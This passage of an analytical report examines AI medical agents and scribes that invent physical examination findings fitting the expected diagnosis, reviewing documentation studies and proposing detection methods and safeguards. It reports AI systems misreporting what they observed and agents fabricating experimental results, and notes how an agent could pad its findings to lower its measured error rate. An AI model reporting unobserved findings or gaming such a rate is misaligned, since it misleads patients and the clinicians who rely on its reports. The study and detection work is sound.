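An invented finding can also discourage other people from doing the examination, which is one of the main chances to catch the agent's mistake. If the record has nothing under "abdomen", the next doctor has a reason to examine the abdomen, but if it contains "soft, no rebound tenderness", a busy doctor might reasonably examine something else.

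A doctor who repeats the examination may still draw the wrong conclusion by comparing the result with the false entry. Suppose the agent invents rebound tenderness on Monday, and on Tuesday a doctor examines the man's belly and finds none. The doctor might conclude that the man is recovering, though his condition may not have changed. If the agent had instead invented a normal belly exam on Monday and the doctor found rebound tenderness on Tuesday, the doctor might think the illness had come on suddenly.

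Other AI systems may also build on a false entry if they receive it as part of a patient's record. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) put made-up details in prompts about clinical cases, and language models often accepted the details and elaborated on them. *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (Medical Economics, 2025) gives rates of up to 83% without safeguards. A completed finding would presumably be harder for a model to question than these deliberately planted details, because it is generated to fit the rest of the case.

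### What is known about actual harm

Clinicians and researchers who use AI tools worry about harm from hallucinations in general. Kim and colleagues surveyed 75 people between September and December 2024 and received 70 complete responses. Of the 59 who answered a question about hallucinations they had experienced or observed, 50 thought these might affect patients' health. Respondents could answer yes, no or maybe to questions of this kind, and it isn't clear whether the 50 include "maybe" answers.

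The number of survey respondents who had encountered hallucinations differs between versions of the paper. It is 37 in the earlier text, apparently out of 61 who answered, and 91.8% in the revised abstract, which would be 56 of 61. The question used a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (frequently), so the lower figure may leave out people who had encountered hallucinations only rarely.

The revised abstract also describes all 70 respondents as clinicians, but the earlier breakdown of the 75 participants includes only 23 physicians. Most of the others were medical researchers or data scientists. Respondents often encountered hallucinations outside patient care. They mentioned literature reviews 38 times, diagnosing patients 15 times and communicating with patients 5 times. Most said they had checked doubtful answers against other sources, which a patient alone on a video call may be unable to do.

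The survey is therefore evidence that people who work with these tools consider harm possible. It measured opinions, not patient outcomes, and included no questions about invented examination findings. In one question, respondents could describe a specific hallucination and its consequences, but the published results include no account of an individual patient who was harmed.

Neither study documents a real patient harmed because an AI system invented an examination finding. Shah and colleagues couldn't have observed such harm, because their patients were actors and nobody received treatment.

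Such cases would be hard to find in medical records. Verghese and colleagues collected doctors' stories partly because reviewing charts is a poor way to study oversights in physical examination. An invented finding would be even harder to spot in a chart, because it would look like the result of a proper examination. If the man's appendix burst two days after an agent recorded a normal belly, a reviewer might conclude that the examination was accurate and the disease developed later.

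## Do clinicians and AI note-takers also record examinations that did not happen?

Clinicians often document examinations that observers did not see them perform, and AI note-takers have recorded at least one examination that nobody performed. Shah and colleagues report no rate of invented findings for the physicians in their study, so a comparison with doctors must come from other research. That research is also relevant to their suggestion that contextual completion is new.

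### Emergency doctors and their notes

For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) had observers follow emergency medicine residents through 20 consultations each at two American teaching hospitals. The residents thought the study was about how they took histories and examined patients. When the researchers revealed that they were checking the accuracy of the residents' notes, three of the original twelve withdrew, citing privacy, which left nine residents and 180 consultations.

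An observer went into the room with the resident and ticked off each examination manoeuvre on a checklist. Most of the observers were undergraduates, but all had trained for the task and scored above 97% on a video test. Other team members reviewed the notes without seeing the observers' records. They counted an entry only if it implied an action an observer could have seen. "Lungs clear to auscultation" counted, because it requires a stethoscope, but "respirations unlabored" did not.

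The notes contained checkable entries for 1,429 body systems, such as the lungs or the abdomen. The observers saw 760 of them (53.2%) being examined.

The other 46.8% are not all inventions. An undergraduate observer might have missed a quick or subtle manoeuvre, and a resident might have gone back to the patient alone. A senior doctor also signed each note and could add their own findings. But pairs of observers who watched the same examination agreed 96.8% of the time, and the scoring was generous to the residents. Feeling the bones of a patient's neck, for example, counted as examining both the neck and the musculoskeletal system.

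Missed manoeuvres also don't easily explain how the unconfirmed entries were distributed across the body. The table shows how many of the checked entries were unconfirmed for three parts of the body.

| Reason for the visit | Ears, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdomen and genitourinary system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat complaint | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
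| Abdominal or genitourinary complaint | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

When the entry concerned the part of the body the patient had come about, 7 of 101 lacked confirmation (7%). When it concerned another part, 75 of 155 did (48%). A thorough examination is harder to miss than a brief one, which may account for some of the gap, but probably not for one this wide. It is more likely that the residents examined the part that was troubling the patient and filled in much of the rest. (Berdahl and colleagues caution that nobody has validated this way of analysing notes.)

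Contextual completion should produce the opposite pattern. An agent that infers findings from the expected course of a case will mostly invent findings relevant to the complaint, such as crackles in a woman with a cough. These findings are also more likely to change a diagnosis. Shah and colleagues give too little detail to check whether their agent's invented findings followed this pattern.

### Templates, copied text and payment

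Payment may partly explain entries like these. In an interview, *How Often Does Doctor’s Note Match What Happens in Exam Room?*, Berdahl says that the length of a note helps determine what a doctor or hospital earns for a visit, and that a few keystrokes can generate a lot of text. Record software offers checkboxes, templates with ready-made findings, and the option to copy text from one note to another.

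Berdahl and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of these tools on the examination entries, but they measured the effect of one stock phrase in the review of systems, the part of the note where the doctor records questions about symptoms in each part of the body. In 97 of 177 notes, the residents wrote that all other systems were negative, or something equivalent. Read literally, this means they had covered all 14 systems, but the recordings of those consultations supported a median of 5. Residents who listed the systems one by one had discussed a median of 4, so those who used the phrase were no less thorough with their questions, but they claimed to have covered many more systems than they had.

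Having a human scribe help with the note made little difference. Observers confirmed 53.6% of examination entries when a scribe had assisted the resident and 52.8% when none had. The study was too small to detect a modest benefit, and all the scribes worked at the same hospital, so this is weak evidence about scribes in general.

Templates and language models can both produce findings from an examination that never happened. A template inserts the same normal findings for every patient, and a doctor who has read them in many notes may learn to give them little weight. A language model fits its text to the case. It can report an abnormal finding as easily as a normal one, and either will look as though someone wrote it about that patient.

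### Visits from undercover actors

Doctors may behave differently when someone is watching them. Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020) largely avoided this problem in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* by sending actors posing as ordinary patients to primary care practices in New Jersey. The 59 doctors and nurse practitioners had agreed to take part but did not know which patients were actors. The actors secretly recorded all 217 visits.

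The researchers then checked each recording and note for a list of tasks, such as screening for depression. They called a task "fictitious" if it appeared in the note but not in the recording. Before any feedback, 18% of tasks were fictitious, compared with 16% after the clinicians had seen their results and discussed them with a coach. These appear to be percentages of all the tasks on the list, including those that clinicians neither performed nor wrote down, so the percentages would be higher if they counted only the tasks written down.

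Most of these tasks consisted of questions or advice, which a sound recording captures well, so the 18% figure is weak evidence about physical examinations. For those, Schwartz and colleagues cite earlier research with undercover actors, in which nearly a third of the recorded manoeuvres had not taken place, compared with 46.8% in the emergency departments. The difference could reflect the settings, or the emergency department observers may have missed some real examinations, which an actor being examined would be less likely to do.

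Even the lower figure suggests that an examination recorded in a doctor's note may not have happened. Nobody has counted how often Google's agent invents findings, so the figure can't show that doctors do so more often than AI agents. The agent was also speaking to the person it claimed to have examined, whereas a doctor who writes a false line in a note may not have told the patient the same thing.

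### What an ambient scribe can hear

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. The doctor examines the patient, then checks and signs the draft. Most of these products receive only sound, so they have no direct access to what the doctor sees or feels.

Clinicians in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* described having to adapt to the scribe. When patients pointed and said that it hurt "here", one clinician would name the location aloud, such as the inner side of the left knee, so that the scribe could record it. Some doctors now say their findings aloud too. Good Morning America describes one who listens to the artery in a patient's neck and reports that she doesn't hear a "bruit", the sound of disturbed blood flow. Others are reluctant to do this during an intimate examination, when an unfamiliar term might frighten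 the patient.

Suppose a doctor listens to a patient's chest, hears clear lungs but says nothing, and the AI scribe writes that the lungs are clear. The doctor will probably sign the note, since the finding is correct. But the recording contained no evidence for it, so the scribe must have inferred it from the rest of the visit and might have written the same thing if the doctor had skipped the chest. A researcher who compares the note with the recording would flag the entry in both cases, although the doctor did examine the chest in one of them.

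### Invented findings in AI-written notes

Published error rates for AI-written notes rarely separate invented examinations from other mistakes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from notes generated by language models. They judged 1.47% of the sentences to be hallucinated, and considered 44% of those serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Omissions were more than twice as common, at 3.45%.

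Surveys of people who use scribes are less reassuring. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a 16-week trial at outpatient clinics on Australia's Gold Coast. The hospital service gave 100 clinicians a scribe, which they used in 7,499 consultations. Of the 43 who answered a survey, about 20 (47%) reported hallucinations, and about 4 of those (20%) said the hallucinations were frequent.

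The invented content included medications, allergies, smoking status and clinical measurements such as weight and blood pressure. An invented blood pressure counts as an unsupported finding here because someone has to measure blood pressure to get a reading. But Memon and colleagues don't say how many of the hallucinations were measurements, and a survey can't show how often any of them occurred. When a senior clinician on the project team compared 18 of the scribe's notes with transcripts, the notes scored an average of 4.83 out of 5 for freedom from hallucination. The two results are compatible, because a clinician who uses a scribe for months may well come across a few inventions even if most notes contain none.

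Another result from the trial is closer to contextual completion. Sixteen percent of the respondents, about seven people, noticed bias in the scribe's output, which Memon and colleagues describe as a tendency towards particular diagnoses "and their typical features". One doctor complained that the scribe had jumped to conclusions the doctor did not share. If a scribe settles on a diagnosis and then adds its usual features to the note, it is doing what Shah and colleagues describe, but the trial report gives no example of an examination finding produced this way.

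Clinicians' ratings of AI-drafted notes are not much help in finding invented examinations. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians in Hawaii to rate 494 notes drafted by an AI scribe. The clinicians rated 86.6% of the notes favourably for accuracy, and the researchers describe hallucinations as infrequent. The rating covered accuracy as a whole, so a note with a wrong drug dose and a note with an invented chest examination could have received the same low score.

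Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, played recordings of four simulated consultations to six scribes sold in Canada. Three of the scribes put information in the note's Objective section, which is for examination findings and test results, although there had been no physical examination.

An AI scribe can mislead readers even when it records accurate information. If a patient says that her ankle is swollen and the scribe files this under Objective, the next doctor will think that a clinician saw the swelling. Ha and colleagues classed this as an error of structure, and two of the three scribes that made it still received the top rating for note quality.

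Clearer examples of a model filling a gap come from software that works with written records. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a system that advised primary care clinicians in Nairobi based on their notes. Reviewers found hallucinated content in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%). In one, the system gave a reassuring examination finding, that the patient had no signs of dehydration, although the note didn't mention hydration. The reviewers put this response in a group of eight that contradicted the notes, so errors of this kind were probably rare, but another 20 hallucinations couldn't be classified because the reviewers gave too little explanation.

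Developers in Taiwan had a similar problem with a tool that drafts handover notes for nurses. According to *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, the model sometimes supplied an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. The developers instructed it not to add values and had nurses check every note, but still considered the risk unacceptable and stopped using the model for vital signs.

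An August 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues, summarised in Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), reports a much higher error rate. The researchers tested a tool that condenses existing notes in a seven-hospital group's record system and does not listen to consultations. They split its summaries into 40,452 statements, and an automated detector flagged 11.79% as hallucinated. Yesil Science describes these as invented clinical details but doesn't say how many, if any, were examination findings. The figure is a reason to distrust summaries of medical records, but it doesn't measure how often AI tools invent examinations.

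AI-written summaries can also pass on errors already in the record. For *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers inserted tentative diagnoses into old hospital records that didn't support them. The diagnoses carried over into the summaries without affecting the standard quality scores. However, a clinician who reviewed 24 of the insertions thought only 14 were unsupported, so the records may have supported some of the diagnoses that the researchers meant as errors.

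### Where the claim about invented examinations comes from

Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond human ears*, warn that AI scribes can produce fictitious content, "such as documenting examinations that never occurred", and present this as something that has happened in practice. An opinion piece in The American Bazaar (2026) later made much the same claim and attributed it to unnamed investigators.

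Topaz and colleagues cite a single source for the claim, a January 2025 article in which a plastic surgeon and two co-authors discuss the surgeon's nine months with a commercial scribe. The article warns of fabrication, but none of its examples is an invented examination. In the closest one, the scribe drafted an email telling a patient that the capsules (scar tissue around breast implants) removed during her surgery would go to a pathologist. Capsule removal often accompanies the operation, but the surgeon had not planned or discussed it.

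The American Medical Association's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day* describes a scribe that The Permanente Medical Group introduced in 2023. When one of the group's physicians mentioned scheduling a patient's prostate exam, the scribe recorded the exam as already done. According to the article, only a tiny percentage of notes contained hallucinations.

The claim that scribes document examinations that never occurred is true, but there is little published evidence for it. The prostate exam error also differs from contextual completion. The scribe apparently recorded a remark about a future exam as a completed exam, whereas Google's agent reported findings that nobody had mentioned. As far as the article shows, the scribe didn't describe any findings from the exam.

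### Is contextual completion new?

Shah and colleagues call contextual completion a safety risk that is specific to telemedicine and, to their knowledge, new. If the risk is simply that a medical record contains an examination that did not happen, it is neither. Doctors produced such records before AI scribes existed, and the prostate exam shows that a scribe can do so in an ordinary practice. The explanation is not new either, since the plastic surgeon had already written that language models sometimes replace what was said with whatever is most likely in the context.

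AI co-clinician conducts the examination itself, which is new. A resident who writes that a patient's throat looks normal knows whether she looked. A doctor who uses a scribe was in the room and can delete the record of an examination that didn't happen. When AI co-clinician reports a finding, no clinician was present to say whether the examination happened.

This advantage of scribes is smaller in practice, because doctors forget. One doctor in the Gold Coast trial found an unexpected passage in a scribe's note and said, "I don't know whether it actually happened or not happened". The doctor added that checking everything could take as long as writing the note. Still, a doctor who reads the draft straight after the visit has a fair chance of catching an invented examination.

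When a video agent conducts the examination, the patient is the only witness. If asked, she can say whether she pressed on her belly or held out her arms, but she may not know that a laptop can't pick up crackles in her lungs.

A finding that an agent invents can also affect care sooner. When a resident adds an ear examination that never happened to the note of a patient with stomach pain, the consultation is usually over and the entry has probably played no part in the diagnosis. An agent can report an invented finding in the middle of a call, when it could still influence the agent's next question and the patient's decision about whether to see a doctor.

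## How can unsupported findings be detected and counted?

Reviewers can detect unsupported findings by listing every examination finding an agent states and checking the recording for evidence of each one. The share without evidence is the rate of unsupported findings, which Shah and colleagues did not measure. This rate can't be used to tell whether an agent reports what it sees or what it expects. To test that, researchers have to change the picture or the patient's movements while keeping the patient's story the same.

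### From a recording to a rate

Shah and colleagues write that anyone grading a video consultation has to track what the agent asked, what happened on video, what was observable and what the agent claimed to find. They recommend time-stamped transcripts and action markers that show when a manoeuvre took place, along with evidence tags and extra reviewers. They don't explain how to turn these records into a rate, so the steps below are a proposal, not an established method.

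1. Save the transcript, along with the sound and video that reached the model. The patient's camera may have captured a wince in a frame that the system never passed on.
2. Working from the transcript and any note the agent wrote, list every finding it states as fact, including normal ones. Split compound statements, so that "soft, with no rebound tenderness" counts as two findings. Keep a separate list of findings that the agent words as guesses.
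3. For each finding, write down what anyone would need in order to obtain it, such as a manoeuvre, a clear view or a stethoscope. Then look for the moment in the recording that provides it.
4. Have two clinicians judge separately whether the recording, or something the patient said, supports the finding. Don't tell them the scripted diagnosis, because a finding that fits the script is easier to accept.
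5. Ask a third clinician to settle disagreements, then calculate

rate of unsupported findings = unsupported findings ÷ all findings stated.

Reviewers should count misreadings of real events separately.

Evidence tags would make the third step much faster, but reviewers would still have to check them, because an agent that writes its own tags could attach one to an invented finding. Even a false tag helps, because a reviewer can go straight to the time it gives and see that nothing there supports the finding.

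A study should also keep calls with technical problems in its data. Shah and colleagues repeated a few encounters after problems such as agents timing out. That is reasonable when comparing clinical skill, but an agent may be more likely to fill in what it missed when the connection is failing.

### A worked example

In this invented consultation, a 67-year-old man video-calls an agent because he gets short of breath climbing stairs. The agent suspects heart failure.

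| Time | What the recording contains | Finding the agent states | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:50 | He describes his week without pausing for breath | He can speak in full sentences | Supported |
| 1:30 | His face is in view under a yellow lamp | His lips are a normal colour | Disputed |
| 2:10 | He tilts the laptop down, and both ankles bulge over his socks | Both ankles are swollen | Supported |
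| 2:40 | He presses a thumb into his shin, and the dent stays | Pressure leaves a dent | Supported |
| 3:05 | He squeezes his calves and says it doesn't hurt | His calves are not tender | Supported by his report |
| 3:30 | He says his scales show a gain of 4 kg in a week | His weight is up by 4 kg | Supported by his report |
| 4:15 | He turns his head as asked, but his collar hides his neck | The veins in his neck are raised | Unsupported |
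| 4:50 | Nobody takes his pulse | His heartbeat is regular | Unsupported |

The agent also tells him that a doctor would probably hear crackles in his lungs. The agent presents this as a guess, so it goes on the separate list.

Two of the eight findings are unsupported, a rate of 25%. The clinicians disagree about the lips because yellow light makes colour hard to judge. If the third clinician decides that nobody could have judged the lip colour, the rate rises to 38%. With so few findings, one decision makes a large difference, so researchers should report the number of disputes as well as the final rate.

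The two unsupported findings would need different checks. Software could flag the heartbeat finding because the recording has no action marker for taking a pulse. The neck-vein finding would pass that check because the agent asked the man to turn his head and he did. Only someone who looked at the picture would notice the collar.

The rate also counts both errors equally, though one may be more serious. Raised neck veins would strengthen a suspicion of heart failure that the swollen ankles already support. The invented regular heartbeat could be worse, because it might stop someone from checking for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can cause breathlessness and strokes. Reviewers could record in a separate column whether each finding later proved true.

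An agent could lower its rate of unsupported findings by adding easy remarks. If it added eight, such as that the man looks alert and is sitting upright, the rate would fall from 2 of 8 (25%) to 2 of 16 (13%), with the same two findings invented. Studies should also report the number of unsupported findings per consultation, and a separate rate for findings that depend on a request or a touch. In this consultation, those are the findings about the ankles, the dent, the calves, the neck veins and the heartbeat, and 2 of the 5 (40%) are unsupported. An agent that reports no findings has no rate, so studies should also score agents on the examinations they should have done.

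Reviewers could apply the same procedure to physicians' calls. Berdahl and colleagues found a similar ratio in emergency department notes, where 46.8% of entries were unconfirmed. That figure would be a poor substitute for a direct comparison because it covers what doctors wrote, not what they told patients.

### How much agreement and how many consultations?

Two clinicians can agree on most findings and still disagree about which ones are unsupported. Suppose they judge 100 findings, agree that 80 are supported and 8 are unsupported, and disagree on the other 12. They agree on 88% of all the findings, but on only 8 of the 20 that at least one of them called unsupported.

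Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance, makes the problem easier to see. Each clinician called 14% of the findings unsupported. If they had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed about 76% of the time, so

kappa = (0.88 − 0.76) ÷ (1 − 0.76) = 0.50,

or halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A team with that result should probably tighten its definitions before it publishes a rate.

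The number of consultations matters most when reviewers find no unsupported findings. If one consultation in ten contained an unsupported finding, a sample of 30, the size of each arm in the video study, would still contain none about 4% of the time. If the true rate were one in twenty, that would happen about 21% of the time. A common rule of thumb is that when *n* independent cases contain no events, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, which is 10% for 30 consultations. To lower that limit to 1%, reviewers would need about 300 consultations with no unsupported findings.

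Kather's *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (*Nature*, 2026) gives a real example with a different outcome. The agent MIRA recognised all 20 simulated patients who needed hospital admission for a blood clot in the lung. The exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 83.2% to 100%, so the result is compatible with a true miss rate of about one in six.

Even that interval may be too narrow. The test cases were four variants of each of ten templates, and Kather notes that the calculation treats them as independent. Findings from one consultation may not be independent either, since an agent that invents one may be more likely to invent another. If so, thirty consultations with ten findings each give a less precise estimate than 300 unrelated findings would.

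### Can software do the judging?

Watching hundreds of consultations takes clinicians a lot of time, and Shah and colleagues suggest using the time-stamped records to build automatic graders. A 2024 experiment shows how such a grader could go wrong.

The researchers used 187 recordings of medical students examining a patient actor. They asked AI models whether each student had examined the actor's mouth, ears and nose, and compared the answers with those of trained human graders. A vision-language model wrote descriptions of selected still frames rather than processing continuous video, speech recognition software transcribed the speech, and a language model answered from the descriptions, the transcript or both.

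The models' agreement with the human graders ranged from 26% to 83%. Across model sizes, the transcript alone gave better overall agreement than the frames alone or the two together, although adding the frames helped a few models with particular examinations. The picture descriptions often missed the instruments or put the student's hands in the wrong place. The camera filmed from over the student's shoulder, which probably contributed to these errors.

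The transcript worked well largely because students announce what they are doing. Whenever a student said something like "take a look at your ear", the human graders had given credit for the ear examination. But the researchers point out that the phrase doesn't show how well the student examined the ear, or whether they did so at all.

The 83% is also about what a grader would have averaged by answering "yes" every time, because the students had properly examined the mouth in 94% of the recordings, the ears in 75% and the nose in 81%.

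A grader can reasonably rely on announcements when assessing students, who usually do what they announce. In contextual completion, the agent reports an examination that didn't happen, so a grader that trusts the transcript would approve the consultations that reviewers need to catch. Newer models may read the pictures far better than those in the experiment, which included GPT-4o and are now old. Anyone who wants to use a newer model as a grader should first test it on recordings in which someone announces an examination but doesn't do it.

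### Separating sight from expectation

Suppose an agent examines the construction worker with the torn shoulder tendon, asks for the empty can test, and correctly reports a weak arm. It may have seen the arm give way or guessed from his story. The recording supports the finding either way, so counting unsupported findings won't catch a correct guess.

Researchers could find out by repeating the consultation with one thing changed. A grounded agent, one whose statements depend on what it sees and hears, should respond like this:

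| What the researchers change | What a grounded agent should do |
|---|---|
| They black out the video before the test | Say that it can't see him, and report no result |
| They freeze the video before the test | Say that the picture has stopped, and ask him to reconnect |
| The actor tells the same story but holds the arm up strongly and without pain | Report normal strength, and reconsider the torn tendon |
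| The actor bends his elbow and lifts only his forearm | Correct him and repeat the test |
| The actor says "OK" but doesn't move | Say that it saw no movement, and ask again |

An agent that completed the case from the story would report a weak arm all five times.

Freezing the video is probably a harder test than blacking it out. A frozen picture still shows the right patient and his shoulder, so a system that checks only whether an image has arrived could miss the problem. The agent can still legitimately describe what the frozen picture shows, such as a rash, but not movement.

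The strong arm is perhaps the most informative change, because the agent has a clear picture that contradicts the expected finding. Suppose researchers run 20 consultations with a weak arm and 20 with a strong one, and the agent reports weakness in 18 of the first set and 12 of the second. It would score 90% on a test that used only weak arms. But it also reports weakness in 60% of the strong arms, so its report has a likelihood ratio of only 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5 and should barely change a doctor's estimate of whether the arm is weak.

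Poor vision could produce the same result, so the researchers would also need a version with a neutral story, such as a routine check of both shoulders. If the agent then reported weakness in only 1 of 20 strong arms, its vision would be good enough, and the story would account for most of the 12 errors. Clinicians should also watch the test without sound to confirm that the arm looks strong. If they can't tell, an agent that relies on the history is acting much as a doctor would.

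An agent that never reported any findings would do well on several of these tests, so the score also has to include the original version, with working video and a correct manoeuvre.

Actors can't repeat a movement identically, and they may perform it differently when they know what the researchers hope to see. Playing a recorded clip into the call would remove this variation, but a clip can't show a new attempt if the agent asks for one. Clips would suit the strong arm, but the badly performed and skipped manoeuvres need a live actor.

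Changing the picture does little to test claims about sound. To test claims about a wheeze that a microphone could pick up, the actor could tell the same story with and without wheezing.

### Simulations that can hide the failure

Many tests of medical AI can't reveal contextual completion because they give the agent the findings in writing. Shah and colleagues warn that this can make text-based tests overestimate performance. If a simulator sends the sentence "the patient winces as he lifts his arm", the agent doesn't have to guide the movement or notice the wince. It can repeat the sentence and be right, so the test doesn't show what it would do with a dark or blurred picture.

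In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which uses one language model to simulate a panel of five doctors. Their benchmark, SDBench, consists of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts each case with a short summary and must request any further information. A second model, the Gatekeeper, has the whole case file, including the final diagnosis, and gives written answers to questions about the history and examination.

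At first the Gatekeeper returned "Not Available" when the file didn't contain an answer. The researchers found that this revealed which questions were off track and discouraged reasonable lines of enquiry. They changed it to return made-up findings that fit the rest of the case, without labelling them as made up. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, both real and made-up, flagged eight as potentially problematic and judged that none had revealed the diagnosis.

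This design is sensible for testing which questions a system asks and when it has enough information to stop. But the Gatekeeper is designed to supply findings that the case makes likely, which a video agent does by mistake. Because the Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, its made-up findings may fit the disease better than a real patient's would. And since Nori and colleagues score only the final diagnosis and the cost of reaching it, a system could report a finding it never asked about without lowering its score.

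MAI-DxO's most accurate version diagnosed 85.5% of these cases correctly. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* reports a similar result from Microsoft's October 2026 paper in *Science*, which also used SDBench. These are strong results for diagnostic reasoning, but they don't measure whether a system can distinguish what it has observed from what it expects.

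Simulated patients can also add details that aren't in their script. In *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education* (2025), Trewren, Fitzgerald and colleagues had four trainee anaesthetists question GPT-4o as it played the patient in five cases about care around surgery. The model added information in 79 of its 547 answers (14.4%). The researchers had encouraged it to fill in minor details of the history, and they judged every addition medically reasonable, so they counted no hallucinations.

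The printed examples all come from the patient history. One patient had smoked for 20 years, another rated the pain of a fracture at 8 out of 10, and another gave exact insulin doses. One patient said they had no dental crowns, although the examination part of the script listed a crown. The reviewers accepted this answer because real patients forget such things.

These additions make a teaching case more lifelike, but they could spoil a test of a diagnostic agent. Suppose an agent expects appendicitis and asks whether it hurts when the patient presses on the belly and then lets go, which the script doesn't cover. If the simulated patient says yes because that fits the story, the agent's guess becomes a patient report, and reviewers would mark the finding as supported. Trewren and colleagues say that such plausible additions would count as fabrication in clinical use.

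MIRA's simulation, which uses 574 hospital cases, is stricter. MIRA examines a patient by calling a tool that extracts the findings from the patient's record. If MIRA requests a blood test or scan that nobody carried out, it receives "N/A" or a message that the test could not be performed. The model playing the patient has instructions to add nothing and to deny any symptom the case summary doesn't mention.

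Those instructions keep the patient from inventing symptoms, but a summary may leave out a symptom the real patient had. The simulated patient's "no" is then a normal answer that no evidence supports. The examination findings also depend on what a clinician wrote in the record, and Berdahl and colleagues' study suggests that such entries can describe examinations nobody did.

The "N/A" reply is the most useful feature for studying unsupported findings, because it tells the agent that a result is missing. Researchers could count how often the agent reports one anyway. They could do the same for physical examinations by having the simulator reply that nobody has pressed on the belly, and by logging every detail the simulated patient adds. This would test whether an agent invents a result after being told there is none, but not whether it can notice on a video call, without being told, that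 the patient's arm never moved.

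## What could keep inference separate from observation?

Developers could require an agent to label the source of each finding, add a component that only watches and listens, or make the agent check its evidence before it reaches a conclusion. They could also have physicians review its work, and give it rules for what to do when an examination fails. Researchers have built and tested versions of most of these safeguards, but nobody has published a count of unsupported examination findings with and without one of them. The tests measure diagnosis, perception or the quality of notes, so they give only indirect evidence about contextual completion.

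### Labels tied to a recording

Shah and colleagues propose labelling findings "observed", "patient-reported" or "inferred", which would let later readers see where each one came from. Suppose the man with pain in his lower right belly presses on it at the agent's request, winces, and says it hurts more when he lets go. If the wince were labelled "observed" and the pain "patient-reported", a surgeon reading the record would know that no doctor had felt his belly yet.

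As with evidence tags, the weakness is that the agent writes the labels and can mark a guess as "observed". A false label may do more harm than no label, because readers will assume the agent had a reason for it.

Medical notes already have this problem, since their Objective section in effect labels its contents as observed. *One note in three* (2026), a census of errors by three AI scribes in use, describes a note that presents examination findings as observed, although the consultation was by telephone and nobody examined the patient. Another patient had taken their own temperature at home. The scribe listed it among the vital signs as an observed measurement, and also changed it from 37°C to 13.7°C.

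AI agents that do scientific research make similar errors about their own work. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark whose developers found fabricated or invalidated experimental results in about 80% of the cases they inspected. The paper distinguishes numbers that an agent never produced from real numbers that the agent attached to the wrong experiment. A video agent could likewise label crackles as observed when it heard nothing, or cite a real wince as evidence of pain in the wrong place.

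A label is therefore useful only if something outside the agent's own wording supports it. A developer could build a check into every reply:

1. Before the agent speaks, software picks out each finding in the draft reply.
2. For a finding labelled "observed", the software looks for an earlier entry in a log of what the camera and microphone picked up. If the sign needs a manoeuvre, the log must also show the manoeuvre.
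3. For a finding labelled "patient-reported", it looks for the patient's words in the transcript.
4. If it finds neither, the agent has to reword the finding as a guess or leave it out.

*TeleMedBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in online consultations, counts a statement about the patient as supported only if the patient said the same thing earlier, in the same detail, or an image already sent shows it. Requiring the evidence to come earlier would be useful on video too, because an agent that reports a weak arm at 3:10 can't have learned this from a test the patient performs at 4:00.

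The rule would need changes before it could catch contextual completion. It focuses on details such as times, numbers, test results and medication, and it exempts diagnoses and reasoning. An agent could therefore say "this confirms pneumonia" without breaking the rule, even if it based that claim on crackles it had invented. Live video also presents a problem that text and still images don't, because some component has to interpret the footage before there is a log to check.

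### A separate component that watches and listens

AMIE's video version, which Nagda and colleagues described in August 2026, is the most developed system with such a log. Its three parts all run on Google's Gemini models. The *Talker* speaks with the patient, the *Planner* tracks diagnoses and goals, and the *Perception Agent* keeps the log of observations. The Talker uses little computing power to reply quickly, and the Planner updates its goals at most once every ten seconds of dialogue. The Perception Agent analyzes a longer stretch of video and sound than the Talker, which uses five seconds. If a patient coughs at the start of the call, the cough stays in the log.

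The list should make the Talker less likely to guess about earlier movements. When it needs to mention how an arm moved two minutes ago, it can use an entry from the list instead of inferring it from the patient's story.

But Nagda and colleagues don't describe any check that would stop the Talker from reporting a finding that isn't on the list. The Talker also receives the whole dialogue and the Planner's current diagnoses, from which it could infer what an examination ought to show.

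Timing could also cause trouble, because the three agents don't wait for one another. A patient may lower an arm and ask "How was that?" before the Perception Agent has recorded anything. The Talker then has five seconds of video and a conversation that strongly suggests a finding. It could ask the patient to repeat the test, but a confident answer would fit the conversation just as well.

The patient's story may also influence the Perception Agent, which is meant to identify cues "within the context of the given conversation". In Restrepo and colleagues' experiment, models that received an X-ray and a contradictory text almost always followed the text. A perception component that knows the history could likewise record an expected sign as an observation. The log would be especially unreliable if models sometimes form a false internal picture of something they were never shown, which is one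 of the two mechanisms proposed for mirages.

A developer could tell the component where to look but not what to expect. For the construction worker, the instruction might be to watch his right arm for 20 seconds and describe any movement, with no mention of a torn tendon. The component would still benefit from context, which would direct it to the relevant part of the picture. Nagda and colleagues didn't test this arrangement.

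### What the AMIE trial measured

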